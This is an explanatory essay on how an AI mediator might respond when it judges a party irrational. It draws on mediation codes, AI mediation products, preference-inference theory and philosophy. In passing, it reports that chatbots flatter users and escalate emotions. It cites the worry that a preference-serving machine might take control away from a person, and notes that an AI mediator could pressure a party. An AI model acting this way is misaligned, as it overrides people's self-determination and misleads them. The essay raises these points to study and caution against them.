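# How an AI mediator should act when it judges one party irrational

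## What a mediator does, and where AI now does it

In mediation, a neutral outsider, the mediator, helps the parties to a dispute reach their own agreement. Mediators work on divorces, unpaid deposits, broken contracts and quarrels between neighbours. An AI mediator is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that does all or part of this job and has no power to impose an outcome. A human or AI mediator may come to think that one party is being irrational, for example because she believes something the evidence contradicts or rejects an offer that looks plainly better than the alternative. People disagree about what an AI mediator should do in that case, and part of the disagreement is about what mediation is for.

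Suppose Maya and Tom own equal shares of a house worth 400,000. Tom offers Maya 210,000 for her half, and she refuses. If they cannot agree, a court will order a sale, which would leave each of them with 180,000.

### Who decides

A judge could end this dispute whether or not Maya and Tom liked the result. So could an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties agree in advance to accept. A mediator can't impose a result, so if Maya keeps saying no, there is no deal. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, defines mediation as a process in which an impartial third party helps people communicate and negotiate and "promotes voluntary decision making". A newer code, the *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) from the Association of Family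 and Conciliation Courts (AFCC), goes further and forbids mediators from ever pressuring parties into settling. Neither code has the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts it.

Maya might also have a one-sided adviser, such as a lawyer or a friend who knows about property, who wants her to do well and considers Tom's interests only as far as they affect hers. Her lawyer may exaggerate a little when bargaining with Tom, since professional rules tolerate some "puffing" from advocates. NYSBA's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that a lawyer acting as mediator may not do this, because parties expect a straight assessment from a neutral person and rely on it more. Maya will probably take "You won't do better than this" as information if the mediator says it, whereas it would be a bargaining move from Tom's lawyer.

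Self-determination is the principle that the parties decide whether and how to settle. The 2005 Model Standards require their decision to be both uncoerced and informed. If Maya freely refused Tom but misunderstood what a court sale would leave her, her decision would be uncoerced but not informed. AFCC now has separate standards for self-determination and informed decision-making. Under the standard on informed decision-making, the mediator must make sure that the parties can get enough information to decide, but may not give them legal advice.

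Impartiality means freedom from favouritism towards either party, in appearance as well as in conduct. A mediator can have opinions under this definition, but the 2005 Model Standards warn against prejudice based on a participant's values, beliefs or performance at the mediation. This makes it awkward to call a party irrational, because the evidence is usually her beliefs and her performance.

### How much the mediator says

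Mediators differ over how much of their own opinion they should give. In facilitative mediation, the mediator runs the conversation and gives no opinion on the merits. A facilitative mediator would ask Maya and Tom what each needs from a deal, look for options neither has raised, such as a later sale date, and let them decide what 210,000 is worth. In evaluative mediation, the mediator assesses claims, predicts outcomes or proposes terms. An evaluative mediator might tell Maya that the court will almost certainly order the sale and that she should expect about 180,000 from it.

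Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger introduced transformative mediation in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994). They saw conflict mainly as a breakdown in how people deal with each other, which leaves both sides self-absorbed and feeling weak. The mediator tries to help each party regain some confidence and start hearing the other. A settlement may follow, but a session can succeed without one.

Many mediators mix these styles. AFCC expects them to explain their approach before the mediation begins, so in principle Maya knows whether her mediator will give an opinion of her case.

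Much of the delicate work happens in caucus, a private meeting between the mediator and one party. The mediator may not pass on what a party reveals there, even indirectly, without that party's consent. Suppose Maya explains her refusal in caucus and the explanation makes sense. The mediator has to go back to a baffled Tom and say nothing about it. A party can also seem reasonable in joint session and much less so in private.

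Reality testing means asking questions that make a party check a belief or demand against facts and likely consequences. A typical question is "What would you have left after a court sale?" A facilitative mediator can ask such questions without stating a view. But the choice of questions can still reveal a lot about what the mediator thinks, especially if only one party gets the hard ones.

### The forms AI mediation takes

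Most AI in mediation today assists a human mediator, according to *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. It summarises documents, suggests questions that might bring out what the parties really want, or drafts offers. Some of the help is clerical. For example, *AAA Launches AI Agreement to Mediate Builder to Simplify and Customize Agreements*, from the American Arbitration Association, describes a tool that helps mediators write the contract under which a mediation takes place.

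Other uses come closer to the substance of a dispute. The Program on Negotiation recounts a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 from a guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and got $275,000. Without revealing it, he asked whether both sides would accept that number if they stayed deadlocked. They agreed, went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000. A sealed number from any source might have had the same effect. If they had stayed deadlocked, ChatGPT's figure would have bound them, which is closer to arbitration than to mediation.

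Greig (2025), in *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, reports a more systematic trial. Greig, a commercial mediator, had a model follow fixed steps to summarise the dispute, list the ways a trial could end, estimate the probability of each, calculate an expected value from those probabilities and the sums at stake, and suggest a settlement. He used twelve anonymised disputes, and in every one the model's figure was within 10% of what the parties had agreed. He carefully adjusted the prompts to get this result and does not report checking them on new cases, so accuracy on new disputes could well be lower. Even a model that always predicted where people settle would not show that someone who refuses to settle there has made a mistake.

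In a second arrangement, the model is the mediator, and each party talks to it separately. Dyspute.ai sells one such system, Adri, which its founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, describes in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. It is meant for disputes too small to justify a mediator's fee, such as a withheld security deposit. Adri first chats privately with each party about what happened, which dates and documents matter, and what a resolution would look like. It then immediately sends both parties a non-binding proposal, to avoid the usual manoeuvring over who makes the first offer. Each party votes to accept or reject it and can tell Adri why in confidence. The other side sees the vote but not the reasons, so the feedback works like a written caucus.

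In later rounds, the parties can react to further proposals, revise an earlier one, or make each other direct offers. Adri tones down any inflammatory language in a direct offer, according to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026).

Adri doesn't fit neatly into either facilitative or evaluative mediation. It proposes terms from the first round, but it does no legal analysis and doesn't predict what a court would do. Mediation providers have asked for a score showing how strong each claim is, but Jackson has held off, partly because language models tend to be optimistic about anyone's case. The original version ran with no human involved, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with one. Since the relaunch in January 2026, a human mediator can read everything, including the confidential feedback, and step in. It is still unclear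 how well any of this works, because Jackson's pilot programmes were only beginning to produce real cases when Mediation Magazine spoke to her.

Other companies are entering the same market. Mediator.ai also interviews the parties separately, then searches for draft terms they are all likely to accept. On 4 December 2026, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform for disputes among businesses, customers and AI agents.

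The model can also join a live chat with both parties, reading each message as it arrives and replying where both can see. Separated parents already use a more limited tool. ToneMeter, part of the co-parenting app OurFamilyWizard, checks a draft message and marks wording that may seem aggressive, humiliating or hurtful (Vertin, 2024). It deals only with tone, and the parent who wrote the message decides whether to change it. A full mediator in that chat would face a harder problem, because if one parent made a claim that looked false, it would have to respond or stay silent in front of the other parent.

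Finally, some couples consult an ordinary chatbot mid-argument. A couple in their forties told the *New York Times* that they bring in ChatGPT to mediate when a quarrel heats up, and that this slows the exchange down. They have signed no agreement about how the mediation will work or what stays private, and one of them may have spent the previous evening giving the same chatbot their side of the story. The 2005 Model Standards say mediators should keep their role distinct from other professional roles, but a general chatbot can go from adviser to mediator within a minute. AFCC includes large language models in its definition of the technology that mediators use, and wants such tools to enhance the process rather than define it. But those duties fall on the human mediator, and this couple don't have one.

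### How many people use it

The best clues to scale come from figures on personal advice in general. The couple appear in a report by Kashmir Hill, published in the *Times* on 29 November 2026, which also drew on an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the newspaper. Faisal's (2026) summary, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, adds that nearly half of these requests for advice, or roughly 7% of everything people discuss with the chatbot, concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI has not published the 15% figure. OpenAI staff had also reviewed the relationship advice and warned that ChatGPT could escalate a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions that have none.

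Anthropic's numbers are much lower. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, which came to about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Around 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, or about 0.7% of the total. Some of the gap probably reflects who uses each product, and some must come from definitions, since Anthropic counted only people asking what they themselves should do, and its "relationships" category looks narrower than OpenAI's "interpersonal problems". Neither figure counts mediations, and presumably only one person takes part in most of these chats. Still, even a small fraction of this traffic would be a very large number of disputes.

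This scale is one reason to examine a model's judgement in particular. If a human mediator tends to think that people who refuse good money are fools, the damage is limited, because the habit affects only that mediator's cases, other mediators have other habits, and the parties can hire someone else. A widely used model may bring the same dispositions to millions of disputes, and retraining can change its behaviour in all of them at once. After Anthropic trained new models on relationship scenarios to make them less flattering, they were less flattering across every kind of personal guidance, though so much else had changed between versions that Anthropic does not claim the training caused it. Parties may also treat a model's opinion as objective when they would not treat a person's that way. Miles Mediation & Arbitration, a provider quoted by the Program on Negotiation, says that AI systems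 "are not influenced by emotions or personal biases". Greig suspected in 2025 that most people would not yet trust a settlement figure from an AI, so this deference is far from universal. But a party who does believe the model is impartial will find it hard to dismiss its opinion of her reasoning.

### What may the mediator conclude about Maya?

If Maya and Tom fail to agree, a court sale leaves each of them with 180,000. This is their disagreement point, meaning what each party gets without a deal. Tom's offer of 210,000 would give Maya 30,000 more than that, and 10,000 more than half the value of the house. Tom would own a house worth 400,000 after paying her 210,000, so he would have 190,000, which is 10,000 more than he would get from a court sale. If Maya keeps refusing, they lose a combined 40,000.

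The mediator knows from these figures that 210,000 is more than 180,000, but Maya has so far given no explanation. Can the mediator conclude that she is being irrational?

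## Why calling a party irrational is a value judgement

The figures show that Maya refused 210,000, but people turn down money for many reasons, some of them good. To conclude that she is being irrational, the mediator has to add a view about what she wants or ought to want. That is a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what someone should believe, want or do that the mediator can't get from watching her behaviour. How much the mediator has to assume depends on what "irrational" means, and people use the word in at least five senses.

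### Five meanings of "irrational"

Calling a party irrational can mean that their preferences are inconsistent. Suppose Maya prefers Tom's offer of 210,000 for her half of their property to a court sale in June, a June sale to an August sale, and an August sale to Tom's offer. Whichever she gets, she would prefer one of the other options. Other cases are less clear. If she would sell her half to a stranger for 205,000 but not to Tom for 210,000, she is inconsistent only if it shouldn't matter to her who buys.

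Calling Maya irrational can mean that her beliefs ignore the evidence. For example, three surveyors value the house at 400,000, but she insists it is worth 600,000 because a bigger house down the road sold for that. A belief can be false without being irrational in this sense. If her lawyer mistakenly told her to expect 230,000 from a court, her belief would be false, but she would have formed it sensibly by trusting her lawyer.

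Calling a party irrational can mean that her methods defeat her own ends, as when she wants cash by spring to buy a flat but holds out for a court sale in the autumn. It can also mean that she chose out of a passing emotion, as when she says no because the other party smirked and will regret it within days.

Finally, people call a demand irrational when it is unfair. Suppose Maya asks Tom for 300,000 for her half of a house worth 400,000. If Tom is desperate to stay, her demand might be an excellent way to get a lot of his money. The complaint against her is that she gives no weight to his interests, which concerns her morals more than her thinking.

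The political philosopher John Rawls called people with this failing unreasonable rather than irrational. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that rational people pursue their own ends as well as they can, while reasonable people recognise other people's interests and coordinate with them. By these definitions, Maya's demand for 300,000 could be rational but still unreasonable.

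Ordinary speakers distinguish "reasonable" from "rational" in much the same way. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked people to imagine a player who has $10 and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger. Participants expected a reasonable player to give 7 to 20% more than a rational one. Another experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational person to do so. Participants also thought it reasonable, though not kind, to stop cooperating with someone who had just betrayed you, which suggests that they did not take "reasonable" simply to mean "nice".

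Most of these participants were North American. In Pakistan, street merchants and rural people who live mainly by barter also expected more generosity from a reasonable person than from a rational one, but among bankers the difference was too small to be sure of. The 2025 follow-up tested whether "rational" simply refers to thinking and "reasonable" to feeling, and found that people associate both with careful thought. They preferred bankers and army captains to be rational, and parents and school principals to be reasonable. Mediators were not among the jobs tested, but weighing two people's competing interests sounds more like a principal's work.

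In the experiment closest to mediation, 291 people said what kind of agent they would want on each side of a negotiation, a legal dispute or a management decision. They tended to want a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other party. So when Tom tells the mediator that Maya is irrational, he may well mean that she is unreasonable, and he might not want his own lawyer to be more reasonable than she is. If the mediator agrees that she is irrational, it takes his side on what is fair, even though it appears to be commenting on her reasoning.

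### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose Tom moved out last year and left Maya to pay the mortgage alone. Here are four reasons she might have for refusing his 210,000:

- She overestimates what a court would award. She thinks a judge will compensate her for the mortgage payments and give her 230,000.
- She puts a price on a grievance. She knows a court sale would leave her with 180,000, but she would give up 50,000 to stop Tom keeping the house.
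- She is angry and will regret it. She knows the figures and normally cares only about the money, but today she can't bear to agree to anything he proposes.
- She is bluffing. She would take 210,000 if she had to, and hopes that a firm refusal will bring a better offer. Tom gains from any price below 220,000, so she could get up to 10,000 more.

All four explanations predict that she will refuse 210,000, but they support very different judgements of her. If she overestimates the award, she has made a factual mistake, which may not be her fault. If she has put a price of 50,000 on her grievance, the offer is worth only 160,000 to her, and she does better with 180,000 from the sale. If she is refusing out of anger, that comes closest to what most people mean by irrationality. If she is bluffing, she is taking a gamble that many hard-headed negotiators would take.

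The mediator could learn more by waiting. A bluffer will probably give in just before the sale, and anger may fade overnight. But no one can learn everything about a person's goals from her behaviour, however long they watch.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for machines designed to infer what people want from what they do. Such machines are usually built on the assumption that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random noise, so their goals can be inferred from their choices. People also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption and asked what an observer could still infer.

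A person can be modelled with three mathematical objects. A reward function, R, scores every action in every situation and represents what she wants. A policy, π, lists what she would do in every situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of her good sense and biases. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

The observer already knows her policy π, so it can predict what she would do in any situation and would learn nothing from watching her further. Yet what it knows is compatible with her having any reward function, provided she is bad enough at pursuing it. For any R, we can define a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it is given, so p(R) = π.

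That planner may look like a cheat, but the problem also arises with lifelike ones. Suppose the mediator somehow learns exactly how Maya would respond to every offer. She knows what a court sale would bring, she is calm, and right up to the day of the sale she would refuse any price from Tom below 230,000 and accept any price above it. On any ordinary reading, this rules out a mistake about the court, a fit of temper and a bluff. It still leaves two explanations:

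- Maya wants money, but she also counts Tom's keeping the house as a loss of 50,000. She pursues these goals perfectly.
- Maya wants only money, but she has a bias. Whenever an option leaves Tom with the house, she underrates it by 50,000.

Either way, she subtracts 50,000 from Tom's price and compares the result with 180,000, so she would respond to any offer in the same way whether the 50,000 belongs to her reward function or to her planner. But refusing 210,000 makes her 20,000 better off if the 50,000 belongs to her reward function, and costs her 30,000 if it belongs to her planner. The mediator can't tell from her behaviour which is true, so to call her irrational it has to decide that her grievance is a bias and not one of her goals.

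When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. The more surprising part of the result is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and reward function for Maya can also produce her policy, with one short extra step to run the planner. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself, and three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

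- Maya wants nothing, and simply does what her policy lists.
- Maya gets a point for whatever she actually does and nothing for doing anything else, and she always picks the action that scores highest.
- Maya loses a point for whatever she actually does, and she always picks the action that scores lowest.

If a mediator treats every choice as proof of what the party wants, it has in effect accepted the explanation in which everything Maya does satisfies her preferences, so she can never make a mistake.

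We can't even use simplicity to tell whether Maya wants money or wants to be rid of it. If we take any sensible account of her, reverse all her goals, and reverse her planner so that it aims for the lowest score, the two reversals cancel out. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program barely gets longer. By this measure, a Maya who wants money and is fairly good at getting it is about as simple as a Maya who wants to be poor and is hopeless at becoming poor.

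Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the accounts people find sensible are more complicated than the absurd ones, because they have to specify how strongly each bias acts on each person in each setting. For example, in one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation was very short.

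### What the theorem leaves open

A mediator may still be able to work out what Maya wants, but it needs some assumptions beyond her behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions would be enough. They point out that people judge each other's rationality all the time and often agree, so they must already share some. For example, everyone in the room with Maya would take for granted that she isn't trying to be poor.

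In their example, a poker player named Alice has a strong hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling fits both. In practice, an observer could find out which goal Alice has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But they add that anyone who interprets a human being this way is already making many normative assumptions.

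Maya can also tell the mediator why she refused. This helps a lot, but the theorem still applies, because what she would say in each situation is part of her policy too. A bluffer will also have an explanation ready, so listeners have to decide how far to believe Maya, partly by comparing her words with her actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reports an experiment in which people changed their ratings of statements about what someone believed as they saw more of what that person did. In the paper's computer model, people believe only what they know to be true, so the model could not yet represent Maya if she were wrong about the court.

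If Maya says "It isn't about the money" and an AI mediator believes her, the mediator is assuming that people usually know their own motives and report them honestly. That seems a fair starting point, and better than guessing. The mediator has presumably learned many such assumptions from the human writing in its training data, along with others that people dispute.

A wrong assumption could do damage. For any action an observer takes on a person's behalf, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also note a "darker side" to a machine that serves people's preferences. Once it has decided what someone really wants and that she is bad at getting it, the best way to serve those preferences is to take control away from her. Their mathematics cannot yet represent self-determination, the principle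 mediation starts from. An AI mediator can't take Maya's decision away from her, but it could still pressure her.

### Which norms count

Shared assumptions help only as far as people share them, and scholars have argued for decades about the standards that good reasoning has to meet. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes some of the experiments behind the argument. In one, people saw four half-covered cards and had to name the ones they must uncover to check whether a circle on the left always went with a circle on the right. Five of 128 university students got it right. In another, participants received false feedback on their performance on a task, and many still believed it to a substantial degree after the experimenters explained that it was fake. Maya may likewise hold on to a mistaken view of her court case after someone explains the mistake.

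How a reasoning problem is presented strongly affects whether people can solve it. When researchers recast the card puzzle as a check on whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp, 22 of 24 people solved it. This counts against the widely discussed interpretation, described in the overview *Reason and Rationality*, that ordinary people lack the basic ability to handle many reasoning problems.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational. As Stich sets out the argument, our only evidence about how people ought to reason is our intuitions about which inferences are good, and we build our norms by organizing those intuitions into a system. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to organize the same intuitions in the same way. The description of the ability will therefore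 match the norms, so the ability can't be defective. People still make mistakes, but Cohen considers these slips, like garbling a sentence in your own language.

Stich uses Cohen's comparison with language against him. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and people may also differ in their underlying ability to reason. If they do, there are several sets of norms, and Cohen needs a way to choose between them. Judging each person by their own norms would excuse any bad inference they are disposed to make, while judging everyone by the majority's norms would count common fallacies as good reasoning. Stich proposes asking instead what experts in reasoning accept after careful reflection. Educated people often find a statistical principle absurd at first, but come to distrust that reaction when they learn that statisticians accept the principle.

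Expert opinion is a good standard for judging Maya's chances of getting 230,000 in court, but it is much less useful for judging her grievance, because nobody is an expert on how much she should mind Tom keeping the house.

Other defenders of ordinary reasoning offer different explanations for the supposed errors. The person may have had a momentary lapse or understood the question differently, the task may have demanded more memory than anyone has, or the experimenter may have applied the wrong norm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is one of these defenders. Grossmann and colleagues cite him and Ralph Hertwig for the view that choices that don't maximise someone's own benefit may be purposeful if moral concerns or the context guided them. Lapses can't be the whole explanation, since people who fail one of these tests tend to fail others. With so many excuses available, a determined defender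 could explain away almost any error. A mediator could do the same for Maya, so it needs some independent evidence that a particular excuse applies to her.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) take a more radical position in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They think people mostly act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and answering from patterns learned from their culture. On this view, being rational means meeting the standards of justification that a particular community enforces. They would expect those standards to vary as manners do. For example, they note that some academic disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative.

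Their main argument is that this theory explains the same behaviour as theories of rational choice, but more simply. Even if they are right, some standards may still be better than others. Explaining why a community accepts a standard doesn't show whether following it serves people well. For example, a community that enforced bad arithmetic would still lose money.

People who build tests for AI have to choose norms too. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores models on games, reasoning problems and psychological questionnaires. A model counts as more rational the more often it betrays its partner in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and the more it keeps for itself in a game with a shared fund. But when the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, models earn marks for "collective rationality" by cooperating, and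 one of the questionnaires gives marks for regulating emotion.

Game theory supports betrayal in the one-off game, but the 387 people who answered Grossmann and colleagues were evenly divided over whether a rational person would betray. The benchmark tests how models behave, not how they judge others, but a developer who trained a mediator to score well on it would still be teaching it one answer to a disputed question.

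### Why the other side looks biased

Tom and Maya will probably have judged each other's rationality before the mediator arrives. Naive realism is the tendency to think that you see things as they are, and that people who disagree must be biased or irrational. Tom thinks the offer is generous and Maya won't listen to reason, while Maya thinks Tom can't face what he did, and both would say they were just describing the facts.

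People are slower to notice their own biases than other people's, which is called the bias blind spot. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work on it by Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) as a reason to doubt that people have a good intuitive grasp of bias. Grossmann and colleagues found a related asymmetry among 207 students at the University of Waterloo, who said they would give away more of the $10 than they expected the average student to give. Those students were not in a dispute with the people they were judging, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how Tom sees Maya. The gap could well be wider between people in a bitter dispute.

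A mediator has no stake in the house, which removes one source of distortion, but its own assumptions still affect its judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann review evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people within one culture disagree about which choice is rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Whether someone seems rational therefore depends partly on the judge's own culture and personality. Similarly, Stich argues that we can easily make sense of mistaken beliefs when we can imagine making the mistake ourselves, and struggle when we can't. If the mediator agrees with Tom that Maya is irrational, it may be only because the mediator and Tom have similar assumptions.

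### Judgements that need almost no values

A mediator can sometimes find fault with a party's reasoning whatever that party's goals are. If Maya adds 180,000 and 30,000 and gets 240,000, she is wrong whatever she cares about. This judgement relies on the norm that people should get their sums right, but Maya accepts that norm as readily as Tom does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this judgement, because the mediator can check the sum without knowing her goals.

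But the mediator has found only a mistake in a sum. Maya may be tired or may have misread a figure. To call her irrational, the mediator would need more evidence, such as her sticking to 240,000 after seeing the correction.

A choice that contradicts a party's own stated goal is nearly as clear. Suppose Maya says she only wants as much money as possible. She accepts that a court sale would leave her with 180,000, she is sure Tom won't offer more, and she still refuses 210,000. She supplied the goal herself, so the mediator isn't imposing one on her. But it has to assume that she meant what she said and hasn't changed her mind. People often give the reason that sounds most respectable, and Maya may find money easier to talk about than being hurt. In that case, she left something out when she described her goal, and her choice may be fine.

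A few judgements are nearly free of values, mainly those about a specific claim or step in an argument, where the party already accepts the standard. Maya refused 210,000 without offering a claim or argument that the mediator could judge this way. The table ranks the five senses of "irrational" by how much the mediator has to assume, starting with the least. The order is rough, and it assumes the party has stated her goals. If she hasn't, the mediator has to guess at them, and judging her methods becomes much harder.

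| Sense of "irrational" | Example | What the mediator has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs that ignore the evidence | Maya insists on 600,000 after three valuations of 400,000 | How much evidence is enough; almost nothing if the error is in a sum |
| Methods that defeat her stated ends | She wants cash by spring but holds out for an autumn sale | That she meant what she said and has no other goal that matters more |
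| Inconsistent preferences | She prefers Tom's offer to a June sale, June to August, and August to Tom's offer | Which options count as the same, and that she hasn't just changed her mind |
| Choices driven by passing emotion | She refuses because Tom smirked | That Maya when calm has more right to decide than Maya when angry |
| Demands that are unfair to others | She asks for 300,000 for half of a 400,000 house | A view of what the parties owe each other, which makes "unreasonable" the better word |

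## The case for not judging the parties' rationality

An AI mediator might not need to decide whether Maya is irrational. Many mediators believe they owe the parties a fair process, not a verdict. On this view, if Maya understands what a court sale would leave her, has heard Tom out and still refuses 210,000, the mediator has done its job, whatever it thinks of her reasons.

People who hold this view claim that a mediator is badly placed to tell whether a party is irrational, and that acting on a wrong guess does more damage than not judging. They can still accept that parties are sometimes irrational.

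### What the professional codes require

The 2005 Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution say that a mediator must not undermine the parties' self-determination for the sake of settlement rates, fees or ego. A company that advertised its AI mediator's settlement rate would be tempted to let it do so. The Standards also acknowledge that no mediator can guarantee that a party's choice is free and informed, but say that the mediator should, where appropriate, remind parties that they can consult other professionals. If Maya expects a judge to award her 230,000, a cautious mediator would suggest that she ask a lawyer and would not give its own estimate of the award.

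The provision that comes closest to addressing irrationality covers a party who has trouble understanding the issues or the settlement options. Under it, the mediator should find out why and look for changes to the process that would help the party understand, take part and decide for herself. For Maya, that might mean putting the figures in writing or stopping for the day. The mediator can do either without judging her reasoning.

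A mediator who can't stay impartial must withdraw. This rule suits people better than models. A human mediator who has lost patience with Maya can hand the case to a colleague, but a second copy of the same model would probably react to her the same way.

A mediator also has no duty to get Maya the best price. Lawyers who mediate must make clear that they don't act in a party's best interests, according to the American Arbitration Association's *How to Avoid Common Ethical Mistakes as a Neutral or an Advocate*.

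Mediation Magazine's *Ethics — Mediation Standards of Conduct* reported in June 2026 that the 2005 text is still the current version, but that a joint committee of the organisations behind it is reviewing it. In *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, Best (2026), a practising mediator, told the committee that practice has drifted away from the Standards' own definition of mediation. According to Best, many mediators now keep the parties in separate rooms, filter what each hears about the other, and act more like deal brokers. Some deliberately stretch a session over a full day so that exhausted people will sign. Best wants joint sessions to be the norm, because people change when they hear each other directly rather than through a mediator's summary. That would count against AI systems such as Adri, which keep the parties apart.

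The codes don't fully settle the matter. Both the 2005 Standards and AFCC's newer ones let mediators give information they are qualified to give, so neither forbids an AI mediator from telling Maya that she has made a mistake in her addition. Both codes also forbid pressure and favouritism, and people can disagree about whether judging her rationality amounts to either.

### What conflict does to people

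Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, offer a psychological argument for restraint. In their view, conflict involves weakness and self-absorption, and each makes the other worse. The weaker Maya feels, the more hostile she is to Tom. His hostility in return makes her feel weaker still.

Bush and Folger stress that this response is normal. If they are right, much of what looks like irrationality in a mediation is a temporary effect of the dispute, and a mediator who concludes that Maya can't think straight has seen her at her worst. Telling her that she can't think straight would probably make her feel weaker and more defensive. The mediator should instead support what Bush and Folger call "empowerment" (becoming calmer and more decisive) and "recognition" (becoming more open to the other person).

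The United States Postal Service chose this model for its workplace mediation programme. Its mediators don't push for a settlement even when they believe they know a fair one, and they don't comment on the law or on the strength of either case, according to USPS's *Transformative mediation*. They consciously refuse to judge the parties' views and decisions, and they take an optimistic view of people's competence and motives. A mediator who followed these rules strictly would not challenge Maya's belief about the 230,000.

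That is a lot to ask, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bush and Folger cite a study in which people described conflict through metaphors, and almost all the negative metaphors were about powerlessness or alienation from the other person. They also cite research at the Postal Service, where parties rated a change in how they dealt with each other among the most important reasons to use mediation. But Postal Service colleagues have to keep working together, whereas Maya and Tom may never speak again once the house is sold. Bush and Folger reply that people want to escape the spiral of conflict even when they have no continuing relationship. That may be true, but Maya may also want to know what a judge would give her.

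They acknowledge that their explanation of why people care so much about strength and connection is partly a matter of belief. A mediator who adopts it is therefore also making a normative assumption about what parties should get out of mediation.

### Arguments from philosophy

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take towards another person. In the participant attitude, we argue with them, resent what they do, thank them and forgive them. In the objective attitude, we see them as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson observed that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can talk to them and even negotiate with them, but you can at most pretend to reason with them.

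A mediator that has privately dismissed Maya as irrational may start managing her emotions. It might wait until she is in a better mood, present the same offer in a friendlier way, and avoid topics that upset her. Some of this could be kind. But when she says that Tom left her to pay the mortgage alone, the mediator will treat this as a symptom to soothe rather than a claim about what he owes her, so nothing she says can change its mind.

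Strawson's distinction gives a mediator good reason not to diagnose people, but much less reason not to disagree with them, because telling someone that she is wrong, and why, is a way of reasoning with her. If Maya got a sum wrong and the mediator answered only "It sounds as if that figure matters to you", it would be managing her.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credence than she deserves because of a prejudice about people like her. In one of Fricker's examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of killing her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He thinks he is assessing her reasoning, but he has already rejected it out of prejudice about women.

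A mediator could make the same mistake with Maya. Suppose she says, in tears, that Tom promised to keep paying his share of the mortgage, and the mediator discounts this because it associates crying women with unreliable memories. It has wronged her as a source of knowledge and may have missed a fact that explains her refusal. If it misjudged her reliability without prejudice, that would not be testimonial injustice.

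Fricker suggests that hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice should give the speaker more credence to compensate, make their judgement more tentative, suspend it, or look for more evidence. Suspending judgement fits the restraint view well, but looking for more evidence fits less well because the mediator would then ask to see Tom's messages about the mortgage. Restraint also doesn't help Maya if Tom is the prejudiced hearer.

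In the 1970s, Donald Davidson argued that we can understand people only by assuming that they are right about most things, by our own standards, and interpreting their words accordingly. This is his principle of charity. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", a similar two-masted boat with its rear mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To work out what he means, you have to assume something about what he believes, and vice versa. Assuming that most of his beliefs are right lets you interpret his words.

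Suppose again that Maya insists on 600,000 when the surveyors' figure is 400,000. She may be wrong about the market, or she may mean that no sum below 600,000 would make up for losing her home, in which case she isn't disagreeing with the surveyors. A charitable mediator would find out which it is before treating her statement as an error.

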